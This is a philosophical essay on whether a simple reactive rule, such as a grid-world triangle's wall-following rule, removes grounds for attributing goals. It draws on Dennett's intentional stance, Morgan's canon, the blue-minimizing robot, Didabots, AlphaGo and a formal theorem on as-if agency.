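# Wall-following, reactive rules and the attribution of agency

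## A path along a wall and two ways to describe it

Wall-following is movement that keeps to the edge of a room, a maze or some other enclosed space. Many animals do it, and so do simple robots and figures in computer simulations. Observers tend to describe it in terms of a purpose, saying that the animal wants to stay near cover or that the robot is trying to find the way out. Often they could also describe the same movement without a purpose, as a fixed response to whatever is in front of the mover. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether, when this second description works, it shows that the mover had no agency, meaning that it never did anything for the sake of an aim.

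In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built a grid world, a simulated floor plan of square cells with walls and four coloured balloons at fixed places. A yellow triangle moves through it one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, unless a wall is in the way. In one sample path, the triangle runs along the walls and turns when it comes up against one. They write that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but that when its path is described by a simple reactive rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", the triangle "seems to lose its agency aspect". The experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so the path alone does not show what produced it.

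A *policy* specifies completely how a system responds to what it has sensed and done so far. Orseau and colleagues write it as π(y | h), the probability that the system takes action y after the history h of its earlier inputs and actions. In a *reactive policy*, the next action depends only on the present input, with no stored map, plan or goal. Teaching texts make roughly the same distinction. Blair (2018), in *Reactive Agents*, describes systems that choose the next action from what they currently perceive and cannot remember, plan or reason, and Nilsson's textbook chapter *Stimulus–Response Agents* covers machines with no internal state.

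A *rule description* states the policy as a mapping from inputs to actions. A *goal description* specifies the system's goal and what the system takes its surroundings to be like. In the formal version, the goal is a utility function that gives each stretch of behaviour a value between 0 and 1. The predicted action is the one with the highest expected value, with later gains discounted. For a triangle heading to the magenta balloon, the utility is 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 everywhere else. Since this calculation produces a policy, any behaviour that has a goal description also has a rule description, though it may be very long.

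A reactive system can still have a useful goal description. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains an entirely reactive network that picks a move from the board position, and Orseau and colleagues point out that this network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a large list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The triangle is a harder case for anyone who wants to speak of goals because its rule is so short.

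### Two wall rules

The rule in the grid-world example is the *turn-when-blocked rule*:

```
if the cell ahead is free:  step ahead
otherwise:                  turn right, then look again
```

(The table that Orseau and colleagues print for such a device turns left instead. The choice of side produces a mirror image and changes nothing else.)

The *hand-on-wall rule* is familiar from maze puzzles. With the left hand on the wall it runs:

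```
if the cell to the left is free:         turn left and step
otherwise, if the cell ahead is free:    step ahead
otherwise:                               turn right, then look again
```

This mover has to start beside a wall. On open floor the cell to its left is always free, so it would turn left at every step and circle the same four cells forever.

The triangle starts in the bottom left corner of an empty rectangular room, six cells wide and four high, and faces up. Under the turn-when-blocked rule, it moves up three cells to the top wall, turns right, moves five cells along the wall, turns right again, and continues around the room, returning to its corner after sixteen moves. The wall is always on its left. Under the hand-on-wall rule it makes the same moves, because the cell to its left is never free and so the first line of the program never takes effect.

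Now let a block of wall jut down into a larger room:

```
# # # # # # # # # #
# . . . # # . . . #
# . . . # # . . . #
# . . . . . . . . #
# . . . . . . . . #
# . . . . . . . . #
# # # # # # # # # #
```

From the bottom left corner, both rules again send the triangle up the left side and along the top until it meets the block, where it turns right and heads down the block's side. Two cells down, the block ends and the cell to the left is free. The hand-on-wall rule turns the triangle left, under the block, up its far side and around the rest of the room, a circuit of 26 moves. The turn-when-blocked rule sends the triangle straight down because the way ahead is clear. It crosses open floor to the bottom wall, then turns right and returns to the starting corner. The triangle then repeats a loop of twelve moves in the left-hand part of the room and never reaches the rest.

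So the two programs are indistinguishable in the empty room but easy to tell apart in the other room. Biologists make a related distinction between animals that stay near a wall only because it blocks their way and animals that steer to stay beside it when it curves away.

It is less clear which path "it wants to avoid walls" is meant to describe. A mover that wanted to keep its distance from walls would head for the middle of the floor. A mover that only wanted to avoid hitting them could turn either way at a wall, or go back and forth between two cells. If anything, the phrase suits the turn-when-blocked rule, which takes the triangle away from the wall as soon as the way is open. The hand-on-wall path looks more like that of a mover that wants to stay beside the wall.

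The turn-when-blocked rule is not quite memoryless, because "ahead" means the direction of the last move. The triangle moves by compass direction, so the rule needs that last direction as an input. Orseau and colleagues' device responds to its last action and the kind of cell it faces (wall, empty, or one of four balloon colours), which makes 24 combinations. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each combination, so there are 4^24 possible devices, roughly 280 trillion, including the turn-when-blocked rule. The device remembers only one of four values, which each move replaces. An animal or a wheeled robot carries the same information in the direction its body faces. The term "reactive policy" is therefore best extended to rules that also use the direction of the last move.

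A robot with wider senses can do without even that much memory. In *wall following*, a short teaching program from Union College, a simulated robot reads the eight cells around it and moves by compass direction. If there is wall to the north and none to the east, it goes east; if there is wall to the east and none to the south, it goes south; and so on round the compass. The program keeps no record of earlier moves, but on open floor it still takes the robot round a jutting corner, because the wall the robot has just passed is still in the diagonal cell behind it.

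### Three stances

None of these programs contains anything about wanting, but people readily attribute wants to them, and even to simpler machines. Blair lists Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, carts with two light sensors that drive two wheels. Each sensor is connected to the wheel on its own side or on the opposite side, and light either speeds the wheel up or slows it down. The four resulting patterns of movement are called fear, hate, love and curiosity.

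The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave what is now the standard account of this way of talking. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduces it with the example of a chess-playing computer whose next move an opponent wants to predict. From the *physical stance*, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but be hopelessly laborious. From the *design stance*, one ignores what the machine is made of, assumes that each part does what it is for, and follows the program. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the machine has certain information and goals and will make the most rational move in light of them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) breaks this last procedure into steps. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to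 desire, and predicts that it will act to further its goals.

A physical-stance description of the triangle would deal with currents in the computer that runs the simulation. "It wants to avoid walls" belongs to the intentional stance. The wall rule is somewhat harder to place. Orseau and colleagues present their devices as a formal counterpart of the physical stance and set the design stance aside, but a rule like "turn right when there is a wall in front" contains no physics. It looks more like a piece of a program, which would put it closer to the design stance. However, Dennett ties design to function, meaning what a part is for, and a bare table from inputs to actions doesn't specify that.

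Orseau and colleagues take two further cases from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) that help to show when a goal description is useful. One is a stone in flight. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground predicts less, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other curve.

The other is the thermostat, which is near the boundary. Its behavior can be described as following a rule (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or as pursuing a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). The two descriptions are about equally short, and for ordinary purposes they give the same predictions. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, spells out the goal version in full. A thermostat set to 65 degrees switches the heating on because it senses that the room is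 colder than that, wants it to be 65, and believes that flipping the switch will bring it there. Dennett is willing, half in jest, to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he then takes away most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

The triangle's rule is as short as the thermostat's, but its supposed goal is closer to the stone's, since an observer can't predict from "avoid walls" which way the triangle will turn or even that it will run along the wall.

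### Two questions

The remark that the triangle "seems to lose its agency aspect" runs together two questions that are better kept apart.

One question is empirical, namely whether the rule reproduces the behaviour, including in places nobody has watched yet. A recorded path is evidence only about the situations that occurred in it. A path round an empty rectangle fits the turn-when-blocked rule and the hand-on-wall rule equally well, so an observer could not tell which was right until the triangle reached a jutting corner. The 24-entry table has the same weakness. If the triangle never comes face to face with a balloon, its path bears on at most eight of the entries (wall or empty floor, in each of four directions), and the other sixteen are guesses, even if "carry on" seems the natural way to fill them. A rule can therefore account for a whole path without fully describing the system that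 made it. The numerical scores that Orseau and colleagues report strongly favour the rule for this path, but they compare it only with the goals of reaching one of the balloons. Goal descriptions face the same test, so anyone who says that the triangle wants to avoid walls should be able to say what it will do in the next room.

The other question is philosophical, and it remains even if the rule gives the right move in every room, with balloons and without. The goal description might then be *false*, because there never was an aim. It might be *idle*, which is a weaker claim. Nothing contradicts the description, but it explains nothing that the rule doesn't already explain. Or it might be *optional*, a correct description that some observers will find useful and others can do without.

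Writers move rather easily between these verdicts. The phrase "seems to lose" is compatible with all three, and Orseau and colleagues conclude by treating agency as a matter of how much sense it makes, for a given observer, to call a system an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states that a system stops looking like an agent once someone perfectly understands its internal mechanics. The next sentence softens this to say that the agent model becomes only one possible model, still handy for quick inference. The first statement suggests that the goal is false or idle, and the second that it is optional. Dennett wrote more plainly in 1971 that the choice of stance is pragmatic, and that one person can consistently take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent and the design stance as its redesigner.

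Bennett's unity condition is a test of whether attributing a goal to an animal adds anything to a mechanical account of its behaviour. An animal may seek food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and a physiologist would probably find no single mechanism common to all of them and absent from the rest of its behaviour. In that case, "it is after food" identifies something these behaviours have in common that the mechanical account misses. By this standard, the turn-when-blocked rule is about the weakest possible case for attributing a goal, since one mechanism produces every turn. An animal that followed walls by touch in the dark and by sight in the light would be a stronger case.

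There are three main views on whether something can still be called an agent when a rule accounts for its every move. On the eliminative view, it cannot, and people spoke of it wanting things only because they did not know the rule. On a view derived from Dennett, the rule and the goal are both correct descriptions of the same behaviour, and the goal description is judged by how well it predicts. On the third view, agency depends on the mover's inner organisation and origin, so two things could trace the same path round the same room and only one of them be an agent.

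## The view that a sufficient rule leaves no agency to attribute

The eliminative view rests on the thought that once a rule gives every move, a want has nothing left to explain. The argument has four steps:

1. The rule fixes every action of the system, in every situation the system can meet.
2. No goal appears in the rule.
3. If a rule in which no goal appears already fixes every action, adding a goal explains nothing further.
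4. Nobody should attribute a goal that explains nothing.

It follows that nobody should attribute a goal to a system with such a rule.

A recorded path could not establish the first step, but suppose an observer has read the triangle's program and found only the turn-when-blocked rule. The rule refers to the cell ahead and to a turn. It specifies no destination, later moment or result that would count as success.

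This view depends mostly on the claim, often unstated, that a goal would explain nothing the rule doesn't already explain. Goals are usually useful because they connect facts that would otherwise look unrelated. If a woman walks past several open shops, tries the door of a closed bakery and then crosses town to another one, "she wants bread" explains all three actions. It also gives a fair idea of what she will do if the second bakery is closed too. The triangle's behavior leaves nothing for a goal to explain in this way. The rule gives its next move in any room, so "it wants to avoid walls" either leads to the same prediction or to a wrong one.

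The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it is about what people should attribute. It supports saying that the goal is not needed to explain the behavior. Someone who wants to call the goal description false needs a further premise, for instance that a complete search of the program would have found a goal if there were one.

### Morgan's canon

The advice not to attribute goals that explain nothing has a well-known precursor in the study of animals. In his 1894 book *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out the rule now known as Morgan's canon: nobody may interpret an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if they can interpret it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale".

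Morgan had long distrusted anecdotes about clever animals. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds* retells one that he criticised in 1886. An orangutan untied three knots in a rope that was too short to reach a key while knotted, and the witness wrote that the animal recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Morgan replied that the witness had observed the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness might not have made that inference. Saying "It wants to avoid walls" likewise mixes an observation with an inference.

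But the canon is narrower than the eliminative argument. Morgan was choosing between a higher and a lower mental process, not between a mind and a mechanism. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* gives Morgan's example of a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. People credited the dog with understanding the latch, but Morgan thought it might have learned by trial and error that a certain movement brings a result it wants. On this account, the dog doesn't understand the latch, but it still wants to get through the gate.

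Morgan did not prefer the lower explanation for its simplicity either. He granted that crediting an animal with reason may often seem simpler, but answered that simplicity is no test of truth. A sudden rift in the earth's crust, for example, would explain the Colorado canyon more simply than a stream wearing away rock over long ages. Later psychologists nevertheless mistook the canon for a law of parsimony, which Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, blames partly on E. G. Boring's *History of Experimental Psychology*.

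Morgan's own reason was evolutionary. Mental faculties vary from species to species, and a higher one may not have evolved in some animals, so a researcher needs positive grounds for assuming it. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find that this reasoning assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If so, an animal whose lower faculty already produced the useful behaviour would have gained nothing from a higher one. Clatterbuck and Sober think the argument is a good one given Morgan's framework, although defending it is not their main aim. But the argument does not apply to the triangle, which did not evolve. For a program or a robot, the advice has to be justified without it, as a general warning against unnecessary additions to a theory.

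In the 1903 edition, Morgan added that the canon "by no means excludes" the higher interpretation of an action if there is already "independent evidence" that the animal has the higher process. This qualification is relevant to wall-following. Someone looking for the light switch in a dark room may go along the wall and turn right at every corner. The turn-when-blocked rule fits that path perfectly, but nobody would conclude that the person had no goal.

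Modern critics think the canon does harm even so. Fitzpatrick separates several principles that go under its name, and two of them resemble verdicts people reach about the triangle. Under the one he calls the Conservative Canon, researchers accept the less sophisticated explanation whenever it fits the data, which in the triangle's case amounts to declaring the goal absent. He objects that they could stay neutral when the data do not decide. Denying an animal abilities it has is also as much a mistake as crediting it with abilities it lacks. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate the location of food, and during all that time researchers could have accepted the less sophisticated explanation that bees follow the scent of returning foragers.

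Under the milder Restraining Canon, researchers merely hold back from the more sophisticated explanation while a lower one is available. Fitzpatrick finds this more reasonable, but objects that it still puts the burden of proof only on the more sophisticated explanation. He proposes Evidentialism instead, under which researchers endorse an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether those are higher or lower. He quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that the only safeguard researchers need against such biases is "empiricism".

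How much this affects the eliminative argument depends on what the observer knows. In *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober treats the canon as a preference between models that fit the data equally well. Someone who has only watched the triangle may be choosing between such models, and then Fitzpatrick is right that the lower one should not be preferred by default. But someone who has read the program has evidence that favours the rule, so the models no longer fit the data equally well.

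### A robot that shoots at blue things

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 LessWrong post, Scott Alexander makes the argument with an imaginary robot whose whole program the reader knows. The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and calculates the average colour of the image. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the blue area and then continues. Anyone watching would say that the robot is trying to destroy blue things, perhaps cancer cells carrying blue dye or terrorists in blue uniforms.

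Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, to no effect, and does the same on every later visit. The usual animal parallel is a digger wasp that inspects its burrow again each time someone moves its prey. Next, Alexander fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera. The robot starts shooting at yellow things, which now register as blue, and neither resists the lens nor corrects for it.

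Adding intelligence to the robot makes no difference to its behavior. Alexander imagines a side module with human-level intelligence that can watch what the robot does but cannot read its code. The module may learn exactly how holograms work and may be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow objects, but the same few lines of code still control the laser.

He concludes that the mistake was calling the robot blue-minimising, because it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and is not minimising anything. If the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to attack people in blue uniforms, that goal was the department's, and it was lost once the programmers had turned it into code.

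The hologram and the lens show that "wants less blue in the world" is a false description of the robot, not just a redundant one. If the robot wanted that and understood projectors, it should shoot the projector, and it doesn't. One could repair the description by saying that the robot wants to reduce whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this repair to overfitting a curve, which is fair because nobody would have thought of the exceptions without reading the program or watching the robot fail. The repaired goal therefore gets its predictions from the rule.

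The best reply in the comments under the post concerns what a goal is. In perceptual control theory, living things act to keep their perceptions within certain ranges. A goal is the target of a negative feedback loop, in which the system senses a departure from the target and acts to reduce it. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and so does a bacterium that swims away from toxins and towards food. If a goal is no more than this, even a short, reactive and complete rule can contain one. The eliminative argument would then fail for such systems, because it assumes that no goal appears in the rule.

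The commenter who raised this doubted that Alexander's robot qualifies, since it is programmed to scan and shoot, not to notice that there is too much blue and get rid of it. The robot's response to the hologram supports this doubt, because it fires and moves on, whereas a robot with a feedback loop would detect that the blue was still there and keep firing.

The triangle does slightly better by this test. At a wall, it keeps turning until the way is clear, which is a sort of feedback loop whose target is a free cell ahead. This is a minimal goal, and it differs from the goal of avoiding walls or following them.

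Another participant objected that a robot whose goal really was to see less blue would shoot out its own camera and then stay still until someone switched it off. The commenter answered that systems need not work efficiently towards their goals, and that people often don't either. This is true, but the more inefficiency an observer allows for, the less they can predict from the goal.

### Robots that make heaps

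Attributing a goal is even more tempting with some real robots. In 1996, Maris and te Boekhorst reported experiments with simple robots called Didabots, which Pfeifer and Scheier (1998) discuss at some length in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*. Each Didabot has two infrared sensors and a very small neural network that implements one rule. If there is stimulation on the left, the robot turns right, and if there is stimulation on the right, it turns left. The designers intended the rule to make the robots avoid obstacles. But after the robots have driven for about twenty minutes around an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes, the cubes lie along the wall or in a few heaps.

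The robots form heaps because their sensors cover only a limited angle and miss a cube that is straight ahead. A robot that approaches a cube from the side senses it and turns away. A robot that meets a cube head-on pushes it along until another cube at its side gives enough stimulation to make it turn, leaving the first cube next to the second. A further cube is more likely to end up where two already are, so the heap grows although nothing inside the robots has changed. When the experimenters move the sensors to the front, the robots mostly avoid the cubes and the heaps no longer form, even though the network is the same.

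The robots have no mechanism for gathering things, and nothing in their network represents cubes, pushing or heaps, though someone watching the arena would naturally say that they are tidying up. Pfeifer and Scheier use them to illustrate that an observer's description of behaviour does not describe the mechanism that produces it, which they call the *frame-of-reference problem*. They add that a mechanism alone never explains behaviour, because behaviour always comes from the mechanism together with its surroundings, and that complex behaviour does not require a complex mechanism.

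Their other example is an ant that the scientist Herbert Simon imagined crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated because the beach is full of pebbles and puddles, but the ant may only be turning away from whatever obstacle it senses. If it were a hundred times larger and followed the same rules, it would walk in a more or less straight line.

The Didabots support the eliminative view better than Alexander's robot does. His robot looked purposeful until someone brought in a hologram or a lens. The Didabots produce an orderly result under ordinary conditions, and nobody would expect it from reading their rule. The rule therefore leaves something to explain, but the angle of the sensors and the way cubes collect explain it without any wish to tidy up.

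The same caution also applies to the eliminative view, because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is itself an observer's description. Pfeifer and Scheier concede that researchers still dispute where description ends and mechanism begins. The builder of a robot knows that the robot contains the rule, but someone who states a rule for an ant has only described the ant. Simple behaviour can also come from complex processing, as when a person moves a hand in a straight line. A path that fits a short rule therefore does not show that the mover contains that rule.

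### A reactive network that plays Go

The machines discussed so far had short programs. AlphaGo's reactive policy network instead has a very long list of weights, and the description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter. Orseau and colleagues call the wall-following path "typical of a reactive system that acts without purposes", yet they cite the policy network as a case where the intentional stance is hard to resist.

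The eliminative argument applies unchanged to the network. The weights fix its response to every position and no goal appears among them, so by the same reasoning, attributing a wish to win would explain nothing further. Anyone who accepts this argument for the triangle but rejects it for the network has to explain how the two differ.

The reason can't be that the triangle is reactive, because the network is reactive too. The argument never relied on reactivity. A table that listed an action for every possible history of inputs and actions would fix the behaviour of a planner with a perfect memory without containing any goal. Reactive rules come up so often in these discussions because they are easy to write down.

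The remaining difference between the triangle and AlphaGo is the length of their rules. A person can remember the triangle's rule and use it to predict the triangle's movements, so attributing a goal adds nothing. Nobody can work out AlphaGo's next move by reading its weights, but a Go player can partly predict it by asking what a strong player would do. However, whether a rule is too long to use depends on the reader. For someone who could take in all the weights at a glance, attributing a wish to win to AlphaGo would be as unnecessary as attributing a wish to avoid walls to the triangle, even though the network would be the same. A defender who relies on length can therefore claim only that attributing a goal is unnecessary for some observers, not that it is false. This position is close to the view derived from Dennett, and it raises the formal question of how to weigh a short rule against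 a short description of a goal.

The defender would do better to apply the argument to the network too, and deny that it wants to win. "It wants to win at Go" is short partly because it leaves out so much. Only someone who knows the game well can use it to predict a move, and they will predict a good move, which is not always the one the network makes. The weights determine the actual move, even when it is a mistake. The moves tend to win games because people at DeepMind trained the network to play well. The purpose was theirs, just as the purpose of shooting at blue uniforms was the department's.

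I do not think AlphaGo refutes this argument, but it makes one step much less secure, namely the claim that a goal explains nothing further. Many different sets of weights would play strong Go, and "it plays to win" describes something they have in common that a list of weights does not show. Bennett's unity condition requires a common feature of this kind, and the triangle's single rule offers nothing like it. The claim is therefore convincing for the triangle but doubtful for the network.

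The defender's argument also applies to people. Suppose that physics fixes every movement of a human body. No goal appears in the equations, so by the same four steps nobody should attribute goals to people. Alexander seems ready to move towards this conclusion. His post opens a series on behaviourism, on eliminativism (roughly, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist) and on why people feel that they have goals. One can hold this position, but it has little to do with wall-following in particular, since it would make the triangle no less of an agent than its programmer.

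A defender who wants to avoid this conclusion needs some other difference between the triangle and a person. One possible difference comes from a robot that Wei Dai described in a comment on Alexander's post. It behaves exactly like Alexander's robot, but it models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. The scan-and-shoot rule specifies all of its actions without including a goal. But Dai's robot fires because of what it predicts the shot will do, which is not true of Alexander's.

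The premise that no goal appears in the rule is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that an observer can write down a complete rule without mentioning a goal, but this is also true of Wei Dai's robot, which does have a goal. The defender should instead mean that no goal is at work in the mechanism. This is a good reason to deny that the triangle wants anything, provided that its program really is the turn-when-blocked rule. But an observer learns this by looking inside, and the argument no longer relies on the fact that a rule reproduces all of the behaviour.

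## The view that the rule and the goal are both correct descriptions

Dennett, the philosopher who has done most to defend this view, argues that a system can follow a rule and also have a goal. "True Believers" begins with two opposed views of belief. For a realist, asking whether a person has a certain belief is like asking whether the person has a virus, because there is a fact inside the person that observers can make educated guesses about. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether the person has style or talent, because the answer depends partly on who is judging. Dennett takes something from both. He argues that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can detect them only by taking the intentional stance and finding that its predictions come true. On his account, if the predictions reliably come true, the system has the beliefs and desires attributed to it, whatever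 mechanism produces its behavior.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested the objection that Martians with perfect physics could predict everything people do without attributing any beliefs to them, so people would be to the Martians roughly what a thermostat is to us. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. If a stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of the broker's finger on the telephone and the exact vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, and Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern in the world. Such patterns persist, he writes, by "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random".

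On this account, explaining behavior by a mechanism doesn't rule out explaining it by a belief, because the two explanations support different predictions. The mechanism explains how these particular movements came about. An observer who knows the broker's belief and desire can also predict what the broker would have done if the telephone had been dead.

The triangle can also handle a little variation. Wherever it starts in the empty room, and whichever way it faces, the turn-when-blocked rule takes it straight to a wall and then clockwise round the edge forever. An observer who says it wants to be at the edge will be right for every starting position. But in the room with the jutting block, the same rule takes the triangle away from the wall and across open floor. Someone who accepts Dennett's view can therefore still reject this goal, or accept it only for empty rectangular rooms.

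### Patterns that survive a complete rule

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) proposes a compression test for such patterns. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. One example is a picture of black and white bars with random dots added. The description "bars, with about a tenth of the dots wrong" is far shorter than a list of all the dots, and good enough for an observer who can tolerate some errors.

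His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is complete and has no exceptions, and nothing in it refers to movement. But one shape of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out any individual cell, as long as it doesn't run into anything.

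Since a large enough layout in Life can carry out any computation, Dennett imagines one that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells over many thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do in that position. The second method is more likely to be wrong but takes a tiny fraction of the work.

This is a better reply to the eliminative argument than AlphaGo is, because the rule of Life is about as short as the triangle's and anyone can learn it in a minute. The goal is useful because it saves the work of applying that rule. It saves hardly any work with the triangle, because predicting the triangle's next move takes one look at the cell ahead. In the empty room, "it wants to be at the edge" narrows the triangle's position from 24 cells to 16, whereas the rule gives the exact cell to anyone who knows where the triangle was and which way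 it was facing.

Dennett also accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, each dismissing some of what the other predicts as noise. If both patterns predict well enough, he sees no deeper fact that would make only one observer right. So a rule and a goal can both be correct descriptions, as can two different goals.

Dennett puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale. In "True Believers", he imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear through which they can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and more ways to act, such as ordering fuel. The simple thermostat could have been controlling almost anything, but each improvement narrows the range of surroundings that would suit the device, so an observer has more reason to say that its beliefs are about this house and its heating.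 Dennett finds no point at which the device starts to have real beliefs, so he regards the difference between a thermostat and a person as large but one of degree.

### Goals and beliefs as a mathematical relation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo formalised part of this picture mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), and their *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the proofs. They study *as-if agency*, which a system has when it behaves as an agent with certain goals and beliefs would, whether or not it is an agent in any further sense. Some textbooks count thermostats as agents, while philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas refuse to. They argue that even if these philosophers are right, a theory should explain the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent.

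The framework starts with a system that, at each step, produces one of a finite set of actions and receives one of a finite set of sensor readings. McGregor and colleagues describe its outward behaviour by a *transducer*, a pair (p, t), where p gives the probability of each possible action now, and t gives, for each action taken and reading received, the transducer that describes the system from then on. This is a policy written one step at a time, and it does not describe the system's internal workings. It also covers readings that the system has never received, so the framework assumes that the theorist already knows what the mover would do in a room it has not yet entered.

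The second ingredient is a *teleo-environment*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. This is also a transducer, but it takes in actions and gives out readings, and at each step it also gives out one of two signals, success (⊤) or no success (⊥). The system never receives this signal. A theorist can connect the two transducers, so that each one's output is the other's input, and calculate S(π, ε), the probability that policy π achieves success at least once in teleo-environment ε. The policy is *optimal* for ε if no other policy does better:

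S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′.

When this holds, McGregor and colleagues allow the theorist to treat the system as an ideally rational agent with the goals and beliefs that ε represents. The success signal represents the goal, and the way ε responds to actions represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs may be false, since ε doesn't have to resemble the system's actual surroundings.

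Under these definitions, every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs. In the "doom environment" used in the proofs, success never occurs, so every policy has a success probability of zero and is therefore optimal. The theorist can say that the triangle wants something it believes to be unattainable, and can say the same of a triangle that moves at random.

That description predicts nothing, so one might ask for an environment in which the observed policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

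One half of the proof shows that a policy involving chance can't be uniquely optimal. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its success probability is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well or better. This result can fail if the theorist considers only a restricted class of policies. Among policies without memory, for example, one that relies on chance can be the single best.

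The other half is a method for building an environment for any given deterministic policy. The environment sends random readings and offers a good chance of success at every step, but permanently removes that chance as soon as the system does anything the policy would not have done.

### An environment made for the wall rule

The recipe is easy to apply to the turn-when-blocked rule. The triangle has four actions (up, right, down and left) and two readings, "free" and "wall", for the cell ahead. In this framework a policy has to act before it receives its first reading, so let its first move be up. After "free" it repeats its last move, and after "wall" it makes the next move clockwise. The environment is then:

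```
required move at the start: up

at every step:
    send the reading "free" or "wall", each with probability 1/2
    give success with probability 3/4
    if the triangle made the required move:
        after "free", the required move stays the same
        after "wall", it becomes the next one clockwise
    otherwise: never give success again
```

A triangle that follows the turn-when-blocked rule always makes the required move, so it has a new 3/4 chance of success at every step. Its chance of having succeeded is 3/4 after one step, 15/16 after two and 63/64 after three, and it approaches 1. Under any other policy, the triangle may depart from the rule before it succeeds, and it may then never succeed. A triangle that turns left at walls departs from the rule the first time it reads "wall", and its overall chance of success is 27/28. One that chooses left or right by coin toss at each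 wall has a 51/52 chance. The turn-when-blocked rule is therefore the only optimal policy for this environment, and the theorist may describe the triangle as wanting success and believing that it must turn right at every wall to remain able to succeed.

The attributed belief also changes sensibly over time. If the triangle moves up and reads "wall", its remaining behaviour is uniquely optimal for the same environment with "right" as the required move. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a policy is optimal for an environment, its continuation after any step is optimal for an updated environment. The update follows Bayes' rule with the added assumption that success has not happened yet, even though the system can't know this.

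McGregor and colleagues explain the twist with an agent that can't tell whether it has already succeeded and entered situation X or has so far failed and entered situation Y. Even if X is nine times as likely, the agent should do what works in Y, because it has nothing left to gain in X. So the triangle can have a goal, and beliefs that respond to evidence, in the as-if sense. Its beliefs here amount to one of four values for the move required next, which is no more than the rule itself has to track.

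Oddly, this description requires the triangle's beliefs to be false. McGregor and colleagues show that an environment can single out a policy only if every reading remains possible at every step while the system follows that policy. Otherwise, another policy could respond differently to a reading that never occurs and do just as well. In a fixed room with a known starting place, the triangle's moves determine its next reading, so most sequences of readings are impossible. If the triangle's beliefs about the empty room were accurate, then, no success condition could single out the turn-when-blocked rule. The theorist has to credit the triangle with believing that walls may appear and vanish at random.

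According to the theorem, every deterministic reactive rule is the uniquely best way of pursuing some goal under some beliefs. Showing that a reactive rule produces a behaviour therefore doesn't show that the system isn't acting as if it were an agent pursuing a goal. But this as-if agency has very little content, because being uniquely optimal for some goal is equivalent to being deterministic, and nobody thinks that a system wants things merely because it is deterministic. The fact that a goal description fits a system's behaviour is not enough by itself to establish more than as-if agency.

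McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a kind of no-go result and direct it at Orseau, McGill and Legg's attempt to test from behaviour whether something is an agent. If agents are just the systems that are optimal for some goal and some beliefs, their behaviour has no special feature for a test to find. This challenges such tests more than it refutes them, because a test can still work within a limited list of goals, such as the balloons in Orseau and colleagues' grid world.

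### Whether everything then wants something

The result also revives the old objection to the intentional stance that, if everything can be described as having a goal, saying that the triangle wants something tells us nothing about it. The objection is strongest for a stone. As McGregor and colleagues note, a system with only one possible action has only one policy, which is uniquely optimal for every environment.

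In "True Believers", Dennett himself raises the complaint that anything could be described as an agent, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. One could call it a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent should stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that this description doesn't help anyone predict the lectern's behaviour, because everybody already knew it would do nothing and he chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

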